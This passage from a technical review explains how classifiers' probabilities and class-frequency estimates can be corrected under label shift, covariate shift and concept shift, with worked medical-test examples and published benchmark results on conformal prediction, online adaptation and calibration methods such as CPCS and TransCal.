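Any standard test for comparing two samples can be used on the classifier's outputs to detect a shift, even if those outputs are not calibrated. If the medical test flags 170 of 1,000 source patients and 310 of 1,000 target patients, the difference between the two rates is more than seven standard errors.

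Lipton and colleagues tested shift detection on MNIST. They split the training digits into three sets of 20,000, for training, validation and use as the target, and removed some of the fives from the first two. They then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they removed no fives, the false alarm rate was correct at every significance level. When they removed half the fives, the test detected the shift more often than a method that compares the images directly, and almost as often as a test with access to the true labels. Detection also improved with better classifiers. At a larger shift, the test detected the change much less often with a network trained for one pass through the data than with one trained for five.

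### Correcting when nothing has changed

Even when there is no shift, an estimate from a finite sample almost never equals the source frequencies exactly, so a system that always applies the correction will alter probabilities that were already right. Suppose a clinic has 50 patients and the disease frequency is still 10%. The medical test should flag eight or nine of them. If it happens to flag 13, the estimated disease frequency is 23%, and the correction raises a flagged patient's probability of disease from the correct 47% to 70%.

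Both Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only when a test finds a shift. Unnecessary correction does little harm in large samples; on Ringnorm it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. But the rule can leave a real shift uncorrected. If the test for shift misses a rise in prevalence from 10% to 30%, the probability of disease for a patient flagged by the weak test stays at 12% when it should be 35%. A penalty or a prior that pulls the weights towards 1 is a compromise between full correction and none.

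### A positive test does not identify the kind of shift

The predictions can also change for reasons other than new class frequencies. Lipton and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their test can sometimes detect covariate shift and concept shift too, but it is a danger for recalibration under label shift, which assumes that only the class frequencies have changed.

Suppose a new X-ray machine produces blurrier images, and the share of healthy patients whom the medical test flags rises from 10% to 25.6%, while the disease frequency stays at 10%. The test now flags 31% of patients, the same share as if the disease frequency had risen to 30%. Each detection test gives the same result in both cases. A user who assumes label shift would raise the probability for flagged patients from 47% to 77%, more than doubling the error, because only 26% of them are sick.

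A negative result is not conclusive either, because two changes can cancel out in the predictions, and a change within a predicted class may not affect the counts.

### How sampling error reaches the weights

BBSE estimates the weights from a measured confusion matrix, Ĉ, and measured prediction shares, μ̂. For small errors,

ŵ − w ≈ C⁻¹ [(μ̂ − μ) − (Ĉ − C) w]

Large weights and poorly separated classes magnify the errors, as in the BBSE error bound. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for the medical example with 1,000 source patients, 100 of them sick, and 1,000 target patients.

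| Measured quantity | Its standard error | Resulting error in the disease frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target patients flagged | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of sick source patients flagged | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Share of healthy source patients flagged | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three errors are independent, so their squares add, and the combined standard error is 2.9 points. Unlimited target data would reduce it only to 2.0 points. Across the 95% interval of 24% to 36%, the corrected probability for a flagged patient ranges from 72% to 82%. This uncertainty is modest compared with the error of leaving the output at 47%.

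### Propagating intervals through the equations

Standard errors like these are approximations for large samples. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, construct intervals for the weights that are valid at any sample size. They first compute an exact confidence interval for each entry of the matrix and each prediction share. This gives K² + K intervals for K classes, or 110 for ten classes. For all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs a much higher confidence level, which makes it wider.

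The second step solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from another until a single unknown is left. At every operation, the algorithm replaces each number with whichever end of its interval gives the more extreme result.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show with a two-class example why this makes the final intervals too wide. The measured intervals are

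[0.3, 0.4] w₁ + [0.1, 0.2] w₂ = [0.6, 0.7]

[0, 0.1] w₁ + [0.4, 0.6] w₂ = [0.3, 0.4]

To remove w₁ from the second equation, we subtract C₂₁/C₁₁ times the first, where Cᵢⱼ is the coefficient in row i and column j. This leaves

w₂ = (μ₂ − C₂₁μ₁/C₁₁) / (C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₂/C₁₁)

To find the lower limit of w₂, the algorithm divides the smallest possible numerator, 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.067, by the largest possible denominator, 0.6 − 0 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.6, which gives 0.111. No single matrix could produce this value, because the numerator uses 0.1 for C₂₁ and the denominator uses 0.

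### Tighter limits from linear programming

Li and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by not solving the equations at all. They keep every set of non-negative weights that would satisfy the equations for some matrix and some prediction shares within the measured intervals. They prove that these are exactly the weights for which

C_high w ≥ μ_low and C_low w ≤ μ_high

where "high" and "low" stand for the upper and lower ends of the intervals. These conditions are linear, so standard linear-programming software can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. In the two-class example, the two methods give:

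| Weight | Interval elimination | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.900 to 2.296 | 1.000 to 2.294 |
| w₂ | 0.111 to 1.200 | 0.118 to 1.000 |

Elimination gives wider intervals than linear programming, and the difference grows with the number of classes because elimination reuses the widened intervals at every step. In simulations by Li and colleagues, with an average of 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples per class, the elimination intervals were on average 1.2 times as wide as the linear-programming ones for two classes and about 1,900 times as wide for 200 classes or more. For 500 classes, linear programming took 1.7 seconds and elimination took 0.3 seconds.

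Such ratios mainly reflect how badly elimination works with many classes, and the shorter intervals may still be wide. In the medical example, with 1,000 patients in each sample and 95% confidence, elimination gives an interval of 1.5 to 5.3 for the weight for the sick, and linear programming gives 1.6 to 5.3. The large-sample approximation gives 2.2 to 3.8. So with two classes, an exact guarantee more than doubles the length of the interval, and linear programming shortens it very little compared with elimination.

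Part of the extra width comes from treating each entry of the matrix separately, although all the entries must add up to 1. Li and colleagues point out that using this fact would shrink the region but make its boundaries nonlinear. Another option is to resample the data many times (the bootstrap). This gives only approximate intervals, but it takes little computation for BBSE, since each repetition only recounts the predictions and solves K equations.

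Both exact methods can fail when classes are rare or hard to tell apart. Elimination stops without an answer if certain lower limits fall to zero or below. Linear programming can leave a class's weight without an upper limit if the data are compatible with a source frequency of zero for that class.

### Prediction sets under label shift

Some users need a short list of plausible classes instead of a probability for each one. Conformal prediction produces such a list, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often it contains the true class. The ordinary version works as follows:

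1. Choose a score that is high when a class fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that class.
2. Compute the score of the true class for held-out labelled examples. Set the threshold so that a share 1 − α of these scores lie at or below it, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

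The set then contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. The classifier does not have to be calibrated, but the new input must come from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

Label shift breaks this guarantee. Suppose the medical classifier's sets should contain the true label for at least 85% of patients (85% coverage). With plenty of source data, the threshold is 0.471, and every patient gets the set "healthy". This is correct for 90% of source patients but only 70% of target patients.

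Podkopaev and Ramdas restore the guarantee by weighting the held-out examples. When they test whether to include class y, example k counts with weight

w(yₖ) / (Σⱼ w(yⱼ) + w(y))

The remaining weight, w(y) / (Σⱼ w(yⱼ) + w(y)), goes to the highest possible score as a safety margin for the new input. In the medical example, the weighted threshold is 0.529. Flagged patients now get the set "sick or healthy" and the others still get "healthy", so the sets contain the true class for 94% of target patients.

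The guarantee holds on average over all patients. In this example the sets cover every healthy patient but only 80% of the sick, because the test misses the rest. A set containing both classes is also of little use to a doctor. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore consider calibrated probabilities the better choice for two classes, and prediction sets more attractive for many classes.

### Treating estimated weights as exact

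Podkopaev and Ramdas prove their coverage guarantee for known weights. For estimated weights, they prove only that coverage reaches the promised level as the amount of data grows without limit, provided that the distribution of the weighted scores has no jump at the threshold. In their test on wine-quality data, the frequencies of the three classes changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Prediction sets that used the true weights closely matched the promised coverage, while those that used BBSE weights fell slightly short.

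In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, treating the estimated weights as exact gave coverage systematically below the 90% target, even though the estimates were correct on average. Overestimates and underestimates need not have offsetting effects on coverage. In the medical example, an estimated disease frequency just below 15% would lower the threshold and cut coverage from 94% to 70%, while an estimate of 45%, about as far from the true 30%, would leave coverage at 94%.

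The degree of undercoverage varies. In a five-class simulation, Li and colleagues found 89.7% coverage with samples of only 50 examples, very close to the nominal 90%. On a collection of news articles with images, coverage was too low when the shift was extreme, with almost all target examples belonging to one or two classes.

To account for uncertainty in the estimated weights, one can compute the threshold for every set of weights in a confidence region and use the highest. If the region contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. In the five-class simulation, the linear-programming region gave 93.9% coverage with samples of 50, and the average prediction set grew from 1.61 to 1.87 classes. With samples of 100,000, coverage was 90.7% and the average set had 1.65 classes, so the guarantee enlarges the sets less as data accumulate.

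Si and colleagues use their intervals to build prediction sets with a stricter guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, so a user with an unlucky sample may get less than the stated coverage. Their sets must reach the stated coverage in all but a fraction δ of samples, and they set δ to 0.0005. In experiments on five datasets of images, texts and health records, sets based on the intervals always met this requirement, while sets built by treating the weights as exact did not. Small shifts were the hardest case. When one class rose from 10% to 18% of the data on CIFAR-10, with 27,000 labelled images, the sets were about as large as those from a cruder method that assumes a worst case.

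### Following frequencies that keep changing

All these methods assume that the target data come from a single distribution. During an outbreak, the disease frequency may change every day, which is known as online label shift. The simplest approach is to estimate the frequencies from a window of recent inputs. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces sampling error because it contains more data, but makes the estimate less up to date.

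Suppose that a clinic examines 100 patients a day with the medical test, that the flagging rates are known exactly, and that the disease frequency has now risen to 30%. The table shows the typical error of the estimate for today, in percentage points, when the frequency has been rising quickly or slowly:

| Window | Rise of 1 point a day | Rise of 0.1 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.6 | 6.6 |
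| 5 days | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 21 days | 10.1 | 1.8 |

The best window is about 5 days for the fast rise and about 21 days for the slow one. The clinic can't choose between them in advance because it doesn't know how fast the frequency will change.

### Online gradient methods and regret

According to Hu and Barria, *Online adaptation to label distribution shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to study this problem. One of its methods, online gradient descent, keeps a current correction and adjusts it slightly after each step in the direction that reduces the estimated loss. The size of the adjustments has the same function as the window, since larger adjustments reduce the influence of older data faster.

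The loss depends on labels that are never observed, but the confusion matrix provides a substitute. In the medical example, the BBSE formula gives an estimated disease frequency of (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 129%, for a single flagged patient and −14% for an unflagged one. Neither value is a possible frequency, but when 31% of patients are flagged, the values average exactly 30%, so many small updates based on them go in the right direction overall. A second method, Follow the History, averages all past estimates. It works well if the frequencies settle down but lags behind a lasting trend.

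Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which is the total loss of the method minus the total loss of some ideal competitor. If ℓₜ(q) is the expected loss at step t after correcting with frequencies q, and q̂ₜ is the method's estimate, then over T steps

static regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(q̂ₜ) − min_q Σₜ ℓₜ(q)

dynamic regret = Σₜ [ℓₜ(q̂ₜ) − min_q ℓₜ(q)]

Static regret compares a method's total loss with that of the best fixed set of class frequencies chosen in hindsight, while dynamic regret allows the best frequencies to change at every step. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average excess loss per step goes to zero.

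When frequencies keep changing, regret depends heavily on the choice of competitor. Suppose the disease frequency alternates between 30% in winter and 10% in summer. A classifier that always assumes 20% has zero static regret, because 20% is the best fixed choice over whole years. But its negative log likelihood (NLL) averages 0.019 per patient higher than it would with the right seasonal frequencies, so its dynamic regret reaches about 190 after 10,000 patients and keeps growing.

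Hu and Barria credit two later groups with stronger theory. Bai and colleagues introduced an unbiased estimate of the loss, with provable guarantees. Baby and colleagues treated the task as online regression and obtained optimal dynamic regret, meaning that regret grows as slowly as possible in the worst case. No method can keep dynamic regret low if the class frequencies jump unpredictably at every step, because each estimate would be out of date as soon as it was ready.

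### A Bayesian method for data streams

Hu and Barria's own contribution is an online version of their Dirichlet-prior method, which updates the frequencies after each input instead of repeatedly processing a whole batch. Without the prior, an online EM update has the form

q_new(i) = (1 − γ) q_old(i) + γ q_old(i|x)

where q_old(i|x) is the corrected probability of class i for the latest input and γ is the step size. The computation per update is proportional to the number of classes, whereas each round of ordinary EM also has to go through every stored input. This makes the method suitable for small devices with little memory.

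Hu and Barria show that faster convergence makes the estimate less precise. In the medical example, the online EM update with a γ of 0.01 halves a small error in about 140 patients, but its estimate then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. With a γ of 0.001, the standard deviation falls to 1.0 point, but halving the error takes about 1,400 patients.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the online method reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and estimated class frequencies by up to 12% compared with state-of-the-art baselines. The batch version's maximum gain was larger. Each target set was built from a single set of class frequencies, so the 12% probably reflects how well the method learns fixed frequencies from a stream, which is easier than following an outbreak as it grows.

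## Why does the same correction fail under covariate shift and concept shift?

The label-shift correction adjusts probabilities as if every change in the unlabelled data came from new class frequencies. Under covariate shift, the probability of each class given the input stays the same, so the correction distorts probabilities that were already right. Under concept shift, these probabilities change, but the unlabelled data may contain no information about how.

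### Three explanations for the same flagging rate

In the medical example, the test flags 17% of source patients and 31% of target patients. If the test detects a symptom of the disease, label shift is the natural assumption, and under that assumption 30% of target patients are sick.

Suppose instead that the flag records a cause of the disease, such as past work in a dusty mine, and that more former miners now visit the clinic. The risk is still 47.1% for each miner and 2.4% for everyone else. This is covariate shift, and the share of sick patients is the average of the unchanged probabilities:

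0.31 × 0.471 + 0.69 × 0.024 = 0.163

Under concept shift, the same flag rate could occur with any share of sick patients. With the blurrier X-ray images described earlier, for example, the test also flags 31% of patients, but only 10% are sick.

| Assumption | Share of patients who are sick | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 30% | 77.4% | 8.7% |
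| Covariate shift | 16.3% | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| Concept shift, blurrier images | 10% | 25.8% | 2.9% |
| Concept shift, no restriction | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

The first round of EM averages the uncorrected probabilities. Under covariate shift, that average is the right estimate and EM should stop there, but its later rounds raise the estimate to 0.300, almost twice the true share.

The Bayes correction fails here even when the true class frequency is known. If a survey showed that 16.3% of target patients are sick, the correction would raise a flagged patient's probability of being sick from the correct 47.1% to 60.8%. The class frequencies changed only because the clinic sees more high-risk patients, and the classifier's probabilities already account for that.

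Applying the full label-shift correction under covariate shift makes the probabilities too high by about 14 percentage points on average, and leaving them uncorrected under label shift makes them too low by the same amount.

### What unlabelled data can identify

Under label shift among K classes, the only unknowns are the new class frequencies, which amount to K − 1 numbers because they sum to one. The unlabelled data determine these numbers as long as no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others'. For handwritten digits, there are nine unknown numbers regardless of image size.

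Under covariate shift, the target distribution is q(x) p(y|x), and in principle the available data determine both factors. The difficulty is learning p(y|x) accurately wherever the target inputs lie. The usual methods need the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is a function over the whole input space, or 784 pixel values for MNIST digits.

Correcting for covariate shift also requires overlap: every kind of input in the target must occur in the source. Tasche (2022) points out in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that two distributions with no inputs in common trivially satisfy the definition of covariate shift. The source labels are then useless for the target.

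If concept shift is unrestricted, no method can correct for it without target labels. The joint distribution q(x) r(y|x) gives the same distribution of unlabelled data for any choice of class probabilities r(y|x), so a method that uses no target labels must give the same output for every r. If it gives a patient a probability s of disease, the true probability could be 0 or 1, and in the worse of these two cases the error is at least one half. Concept shift can also leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, and then the unlabelled data cannot be used to detect it.

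### Calibration on average depends on the mix of inputs

The true p(y|x) needs no correction under covariate shift, but a fitted classifier only approximates it. Even a classifier with canonical calibration on the source can become miscalibrated on the target, because canonical calibration guarantees only that the probabilities are right on average over all inputs with the same output. Covariate shift can change the mix of those inputs, and therefore the average.

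Suppose flagged patients have either strong or weak findings, as in the earlier example, but the classifier outputs 47.1% for all of them. In the source, 87% of patients with strong findings are sick, compared with 20% of those with weak ones, and 47.1% is the correct average over both groups.

Suppose that covariate shift raises the share of flagged patients from 17% to 31%. Then 35% of flagged patients are sick if all the additional flagged patients have weak findings, and 65% are sick if they all have strong findings. The classifier outputs 47.1% for flagged patients in both cases, and the flagging rate is the same. Under label shift, this problem could not arise because the proportions of strong and weak findings within each class would stay fixed.

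Tasche proves that label shift always remains label shift when we replace the full input with a summary, such as a predicted class, which is why a confusion matrix works. Tasche also proves that covariate shift remains covariate shift for every overlapping target only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning that the full input contains no further information about the class. For example, in a target made up only of patients with strong findings, the probability of disease given the full input has not changed, but the probability given the flag has risen from 47% to 87%.

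Reducing a continuous input to a predicted class can distort the estimated class frequencies. For example, 30% of patients in the source are sick, and a measurement x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1.5 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. In the target, x has a mean of 2.5 and slightly more spread. Averaging the true p(y|x) over the target gives a disease frequency of 76%. Replacing each measurement with its more probable class, and using the source frequency of disease for each predicted class, gives only 63%. This estimate is too low because patients whom the classifier labels sick have higher measurements in the target than in the source, so a larger share of them are sick.

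A model can also be badly wrong in regions where it had little training data. If most target inputs fall in those regions, errors that hardly affected calibration on the source will dominate calibration on the target.

### Weighting the labelled examples by input

One remedy is to give each labelled source example the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so that the source resembles the target. For any loss L that we can compute for a single example, covariate shift implies

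E_q[L] = E_p[w(x) L]

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) explains that the same weights give the class frequencies. In the mining example, the weight is 0.31/0.17 = 1.82 for flagged patients and 0.69/0.83 = 0.83 for the others. In the source, 8% of patients are sick and flagged, and 2% are sick but not flagged. The weighted sum of these two shares is again 16.3%.

To calibrate a classifier for the target, we can fit a temperature on weighted source examples. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed this approach as CPCS. They estimate the weights by training a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and outputs the correct probability g(x) that an input comes from the source, then

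w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

For a flagged patient, g is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.31) = 0.354, which gives the weight of 1.82.

CPCS also trains a layer that transforms the inputs to make source and target harder for the discriminator to separate. This is meant to keep the weights small, but Tasche's result also applies to the transformed inputs, so covariate shift may no longer hold for them if the layer discards information about the class.

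*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) presents TransCal, which uses the same kind of discriminator but tries to limit the effect of extreme weights. It raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so with λ = 0.5 a weight of 100 becomes 10. It also reduces noise with control variates, which are quantities whose average is known in advance. For example, the weights should average 1, so if they average more in a sample, TransCal adjusts the estimated calibration error to compensate.

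TransCal sets λ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated calibration error. This is a questionable way to set λ, because the weights that give the smallest estimate are not necessarily the most accurate.

### Why the variance of the weights grows

Small errors in the discriminator can cause large errors in the weights. If the correct value of g for an input is 0.01, its weight is 99. If the discriminator outputs 0.02 instead, the weight is 49. In the error bound that Park and colleagues prove for CPCS, the discriminator's error is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. With U = 99, this factor is 100 million.

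Even exact weights can leave very little usable data. A standard approximation is that n weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as n/E_p[w²] unweighted ones. If the mean of one normally distributed feature shifts by d standard deviations, E_p[w²] equals exp(d²), or about 55 for d = 2. If the means of ten independent features each shift by one standard deviation, it equals exp(10), so about 22,000 labelled examples give only as much precision as one unweighted example. Wang and colleagues bound the variance with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, which includes E_p[w²].

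Label shift is much easier in this respect because the weights depend only on the class. In the medical example, the largest weight is 3, and 1,000 weighted patients give an effective sample size of about 690.

Park and colleagues tested CPCS on digits and office objects. USPS is another collection of handwritten digits like MNIST, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the target, in percent:

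| Source and target | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Weights alone | CPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Office objects, camera to Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

The weights helped a lot in the shift from USPS to MNIST but made temperature scaling worse in two other rows. From MNIST to SVHN, the result with weights alone had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across runs of the same algorithm. Most MNIST images had weights close to zero in that shift, so the calibration depended on a few images whose weights were poorly estimated.

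In the last row, temperature scaling on the source almost doubled the error. The classifier was wrong on 70% of the Amazon pictures, but after scaling its average confidence was about 96%. Calibration used only 74 camera pictures, and the classifier probably got nearly all of them right, so the fitted temperature made it more confident.

Wang and colleagues compared more methods on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. The average ECE was 26.8% without calibration, 16.8% after temperature scaling, 19.8% with CPCS and 13.5% with TransCal. Vector scaling, which works well before EM, only reduced it to 18.9%. Its class bias terms match the average probabilities to the source labels, but this match may not hold for a new mix of inputs.

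### How calibration fails in practice

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the best-known demonstration that calibration can fail badly, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly corrupted images, but the error rose sharply as the corruption became stronger. The researchers also replaced some feature values at random in data about clicks on online ads, and there temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no calibration.

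Temperature scaling cannot adapt to corruption, because the fitted temperature is the same for a clean image and a blurred one. Weighting would probably not help much either, since clean collections contain few images that resemble badly blurred ones. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But the probabilities got worse with every method as the shift grew.

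In 2025, Moreo tested the specialised methods on a milder shift in text. He trained three language models to recognise positive reviews on one of three websites (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) and tested them on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another. Overall, neither CPCS nor TransCal beat Platt scaling fitted on the source data. Both beat it consistently when the source was Yelp, which has reviews of businesses, while the other two sites have reviews of films. Weighting may therefore be worth the extra noise only when the shift is large.

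EM calibrated poorly in these experiments. Adding bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) improved it slightly, while running EM after TransCal gave extremely bad results. Averaging the classifier's probabilities estimated class frequencies better than EM, the soft confusion matrix or KDEy did. The overall ranking of methods was almost the reverse of their ranking under label shift.

Averaging TransCal's probabilities gave the most accurate frequency estimates, but this result may be misleading. All three collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and Moreo drew the test sets at random, so about half of the reviews were positive in every mixture. Always estimating 50% would have been wrong by only about 2.5 percentage points on average. In the label-shift experiments, where the true share ranged from 0 to 100%, averaging TransCal's probabilities was typically wrong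 by about 20 points, not much better than the 25 points for always estimating 50%. TransCal may have done well on the reviews partly because it pulls probabilities towards one half. Because the collections were balanced, EM was also estimating changes in class frequencies that had not occurred.

### What extra information would make the harder cases solvable

*Labels from the target* help under any kind of shift. In the medical example, the three explanations for the 31% imply that 77%, 47% or 26% of flagged patients are sick. Confirmed diagnoses for 50 flagged patients would give an estimate of this share with a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell the three apart. On Office-Home, fitting the temperature with target labels reduced the average ECE to 6.2%, less than half of TransCal's error. If covariate shift holds, labels help most for kinds of inputs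 that are rare in the source. Under concept shift, developers need labels wherever the relation between input and class may have changed.

A causal account can justify assuming that one part of the distribution stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. Pneumonia causes coughing, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic, and a model that assumes covariate shift would not account for this. If the input is instead whether the patient has worked in a mine, the causal direction is reversed and the probabilities should stay as they are.

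*A limit on how far p(y|x) can move* gives a range instead of a single answer. If the probability of disease has changed by at most 5 percentage points for both flagged and unflagged patients, between 13% and 21% of the target patients in the medical example are sick. The limit has to come from experience, such as how much the probabilities changed between earlier years.

A different restriction, which Tasche discusses as "covariate shift with posterior drift", requires the new probability to be an increasing function of the old one, so patients keep their order of risk. With two classes, the Bayes correction is a special case in which one number, the odds multiplier, determines the whole function. Without that special form, unlabelled data cannot determine the function, because many increasing functions fit the same inputs. But the function's only input is the old probability, so a modest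 number of target labels can be enough to estimate it, for example by fitting Platt scaling to them.

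## What happens when the classes themselves also look different?

If the classes themselves also look different, the label-shift correction gives biased estimates of the class frequencies, and more unlabelled data doesn't remove the bias. A check on unlabelled data can sometimes reveal the problem, but some changes in appearance are impossible to detect without target labels.

### Why real shifts are seldom pure

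A new hospital has different scanners as well as a different share of sick patients. An outbreak makes a disease more common and can also change how severe the typical case is. *RLSbench* gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. Any of these differences can change the data a classifier receives for sick patients, so that q(x|y) differs from p(x|y).

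A classifier's error rates can differ even between similar scanners. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports one system's results on four sets of scans from a single vendor's machines. Under label shift, a fixed threshold should give the same sensitivity (the share of sick patients flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy patients not flagged) in every set. But a threshold that gave 91% sensitivity and 71% specificity in one set gave 76% for both in another. Chance may explain part of the difference. If these rates are accurate and half the patients in the second set had the disease, an estimate using the first set's confusion matrix would put the disease frequency at 34%.

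### A test that detects fewer of the sick

Suppose that the disease frequency in the medical example rises from 10% to 30%, but the new cases are milder and the test flags only 60% of the sick instead of 80%. It still flags 10% of the healthy, so it flags 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25% of target patients. The confusion matrix from the source then gives a disease frequency of

(0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.214

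The estimate is 8.6 percentage points too low, however many patients the clinic tests. The probabilities are wrong too:

| | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.0% | 16.0% |
| Uncorrected | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| Corrected with the estimated frequency (21.4%) | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Corrected with the true frequency (30%) | 77.4% | 8.7% |

The correction is still better than none here, but an unflagged patient's true probability of being sick is almost three times the corrected one. This error remains even when the true frequency is known, because Bayes' rule is also using the old sensitivity.

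If the target sensitivity is a′ and the target false positive rate is b′, the estimate becomes

[b′ − 0.10 + q(a′ − b′)] / 0.70

A drop in sensitivity lowers the estimate by an amount proportional to the true frequency q. A change in the false positive rate distorts the estimate most when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients are sick and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 12%, the estimate is 3.8%.

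### Checking whether the target is a mixture of the source classes

Label shift has a consequence that we can test without labels. The target inputs must look like a mixture of the source classes:

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y)

If no set of class frequencies reproduces the distribution of target inputs, the label-shift assumption is false. Testing this takes more information than estimating the frequencies. With only "flagged" and "not flagged", any flagging rate between 10% and 80% fits some disease frequency, so the 25% above would fit even if the assumption were false.

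The version of the test with strong and weak findings can reveal the problem. In the source, 60% of the sick have strong findings and 20% have weak ones, compared with 1% and 9% of the healthy. Suppose that among the milder cases, 30% have strong findings and 30% have weak ones. Out of 1,000 target patients, we would expect 97 with strong findings and 153 with weak ones. The best-fitting mixture of the source classes has a disease frequency of 17% and would give 111 strong and 109 weak findings. The chi-square statistic for this misfit is about 21. If the source rates are known exactly, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of samples.

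For images, Lipton and colleagues propose a kernel check in the appendix of their BBSE paper. A kernel k(u, v) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and φ is a function that turns an input into features. The check computes

‖(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(φ(xⱼ), ·)‖²

The first sum covers the n labelled source examples, each weighted by the estimated weight of its class, and the second covers the m target inputs. For any point, the two terms are its average similarity to the reweighted source and to the target. If label shift is a good approximation, sampling error in the two averages and in the weights should be enough to explain the gap between the terms. Lipton and colleagues report no experiments with this check.

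If φ keeps only the predicted class, the gap is zero because BBSE sets the weights to make the predicted classes match. *Automatic dataset shift identification* (2024) gives evidence for using richer features. On medical images, comparing a classifier's outputs reliably detected changes in prevalence but was not sufficient to detect changes in how the images were acquired. Detecting those required features from a self-supervised encoder, a network trained on images without labels for the task.

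### What the check cannot see

The check can flag harmless changes. If a new scanner prints a logo in the corner of every X-ray, rich features will differ even if the classifier ignores the logo and its error rates stay the same.

More seriously, the check can pass when the estimate is wrong. Suppose that two sevenths of the sick patients in the target are at an early stage and have X-rays just like those of healthy people, while the rest look like the sick patients in the source. The test's sensitivity is then 5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.1 = 60%. When 30% of patients are sick, the X-rays are exactly what we would see if 21.4% were sick and the appearance of sick patients' X-rays had not changed. No check on unlabelled X-rays can distinguish the two situations, even with unlimited data.

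*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents UPA, which recalibrates a classifier for a new scanner by assuming that prevalence is roughly unchanged. Label-shift correction makes the opposite assumption, so when the share of flagged patients rises from 17% to 25%, it attributes the whole rise to higher prevalence, while UPA attributes it to the scanner. Both methods are wrong if prevalence and the scanner both changed. The paper advises against using UPA for automatic recalibration when too little is known about the cause of the shift, and the same advice makes sense for label-shift correction.

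### How reweighting performs on realistic shifts

*RLSbench* is the largest test of label-shift correction when the classes also look different. It uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, each with several versions, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The researchers trained on one version, then resampled the target sets to change their class frequencies by varying amounts, which gave 560 source-target pairs. They estimated the target frequencies with RLLS, the penalised confusion-matrix method, and used them to reweight the classifier's probabilities.

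The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained only on source data:

| Dataset | Difference between source and target | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | Later years | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Tumour detection | Other hospitals | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Office-Home | Product pictures to art, clip art and photographs | 59.4 | 57.9 |
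| VisDA | Computer-generated images to photographs | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| DomainNet | Photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Average of all 11 image datasets | | 68.9 | 69.0 |

Reweighting helped when the classes looked only slightly different but did harm when they looked very different. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on photographs makes many new errors on sketches, and RLLS treats these errors as changes in class frequencies. The averages in the table also include target sets from the same version as the source, where label shift holds exactly, so the harm on sketches alone may be greater.

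For classifiers that had been adapted to the target, reweighting usually improved accuracy considerably when class frequencies changed a lot, and had little effect when they changed only slightly. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the reweighted probabilities were calibrated. They are also weak evidence about EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), since RLLS was the default estimator.

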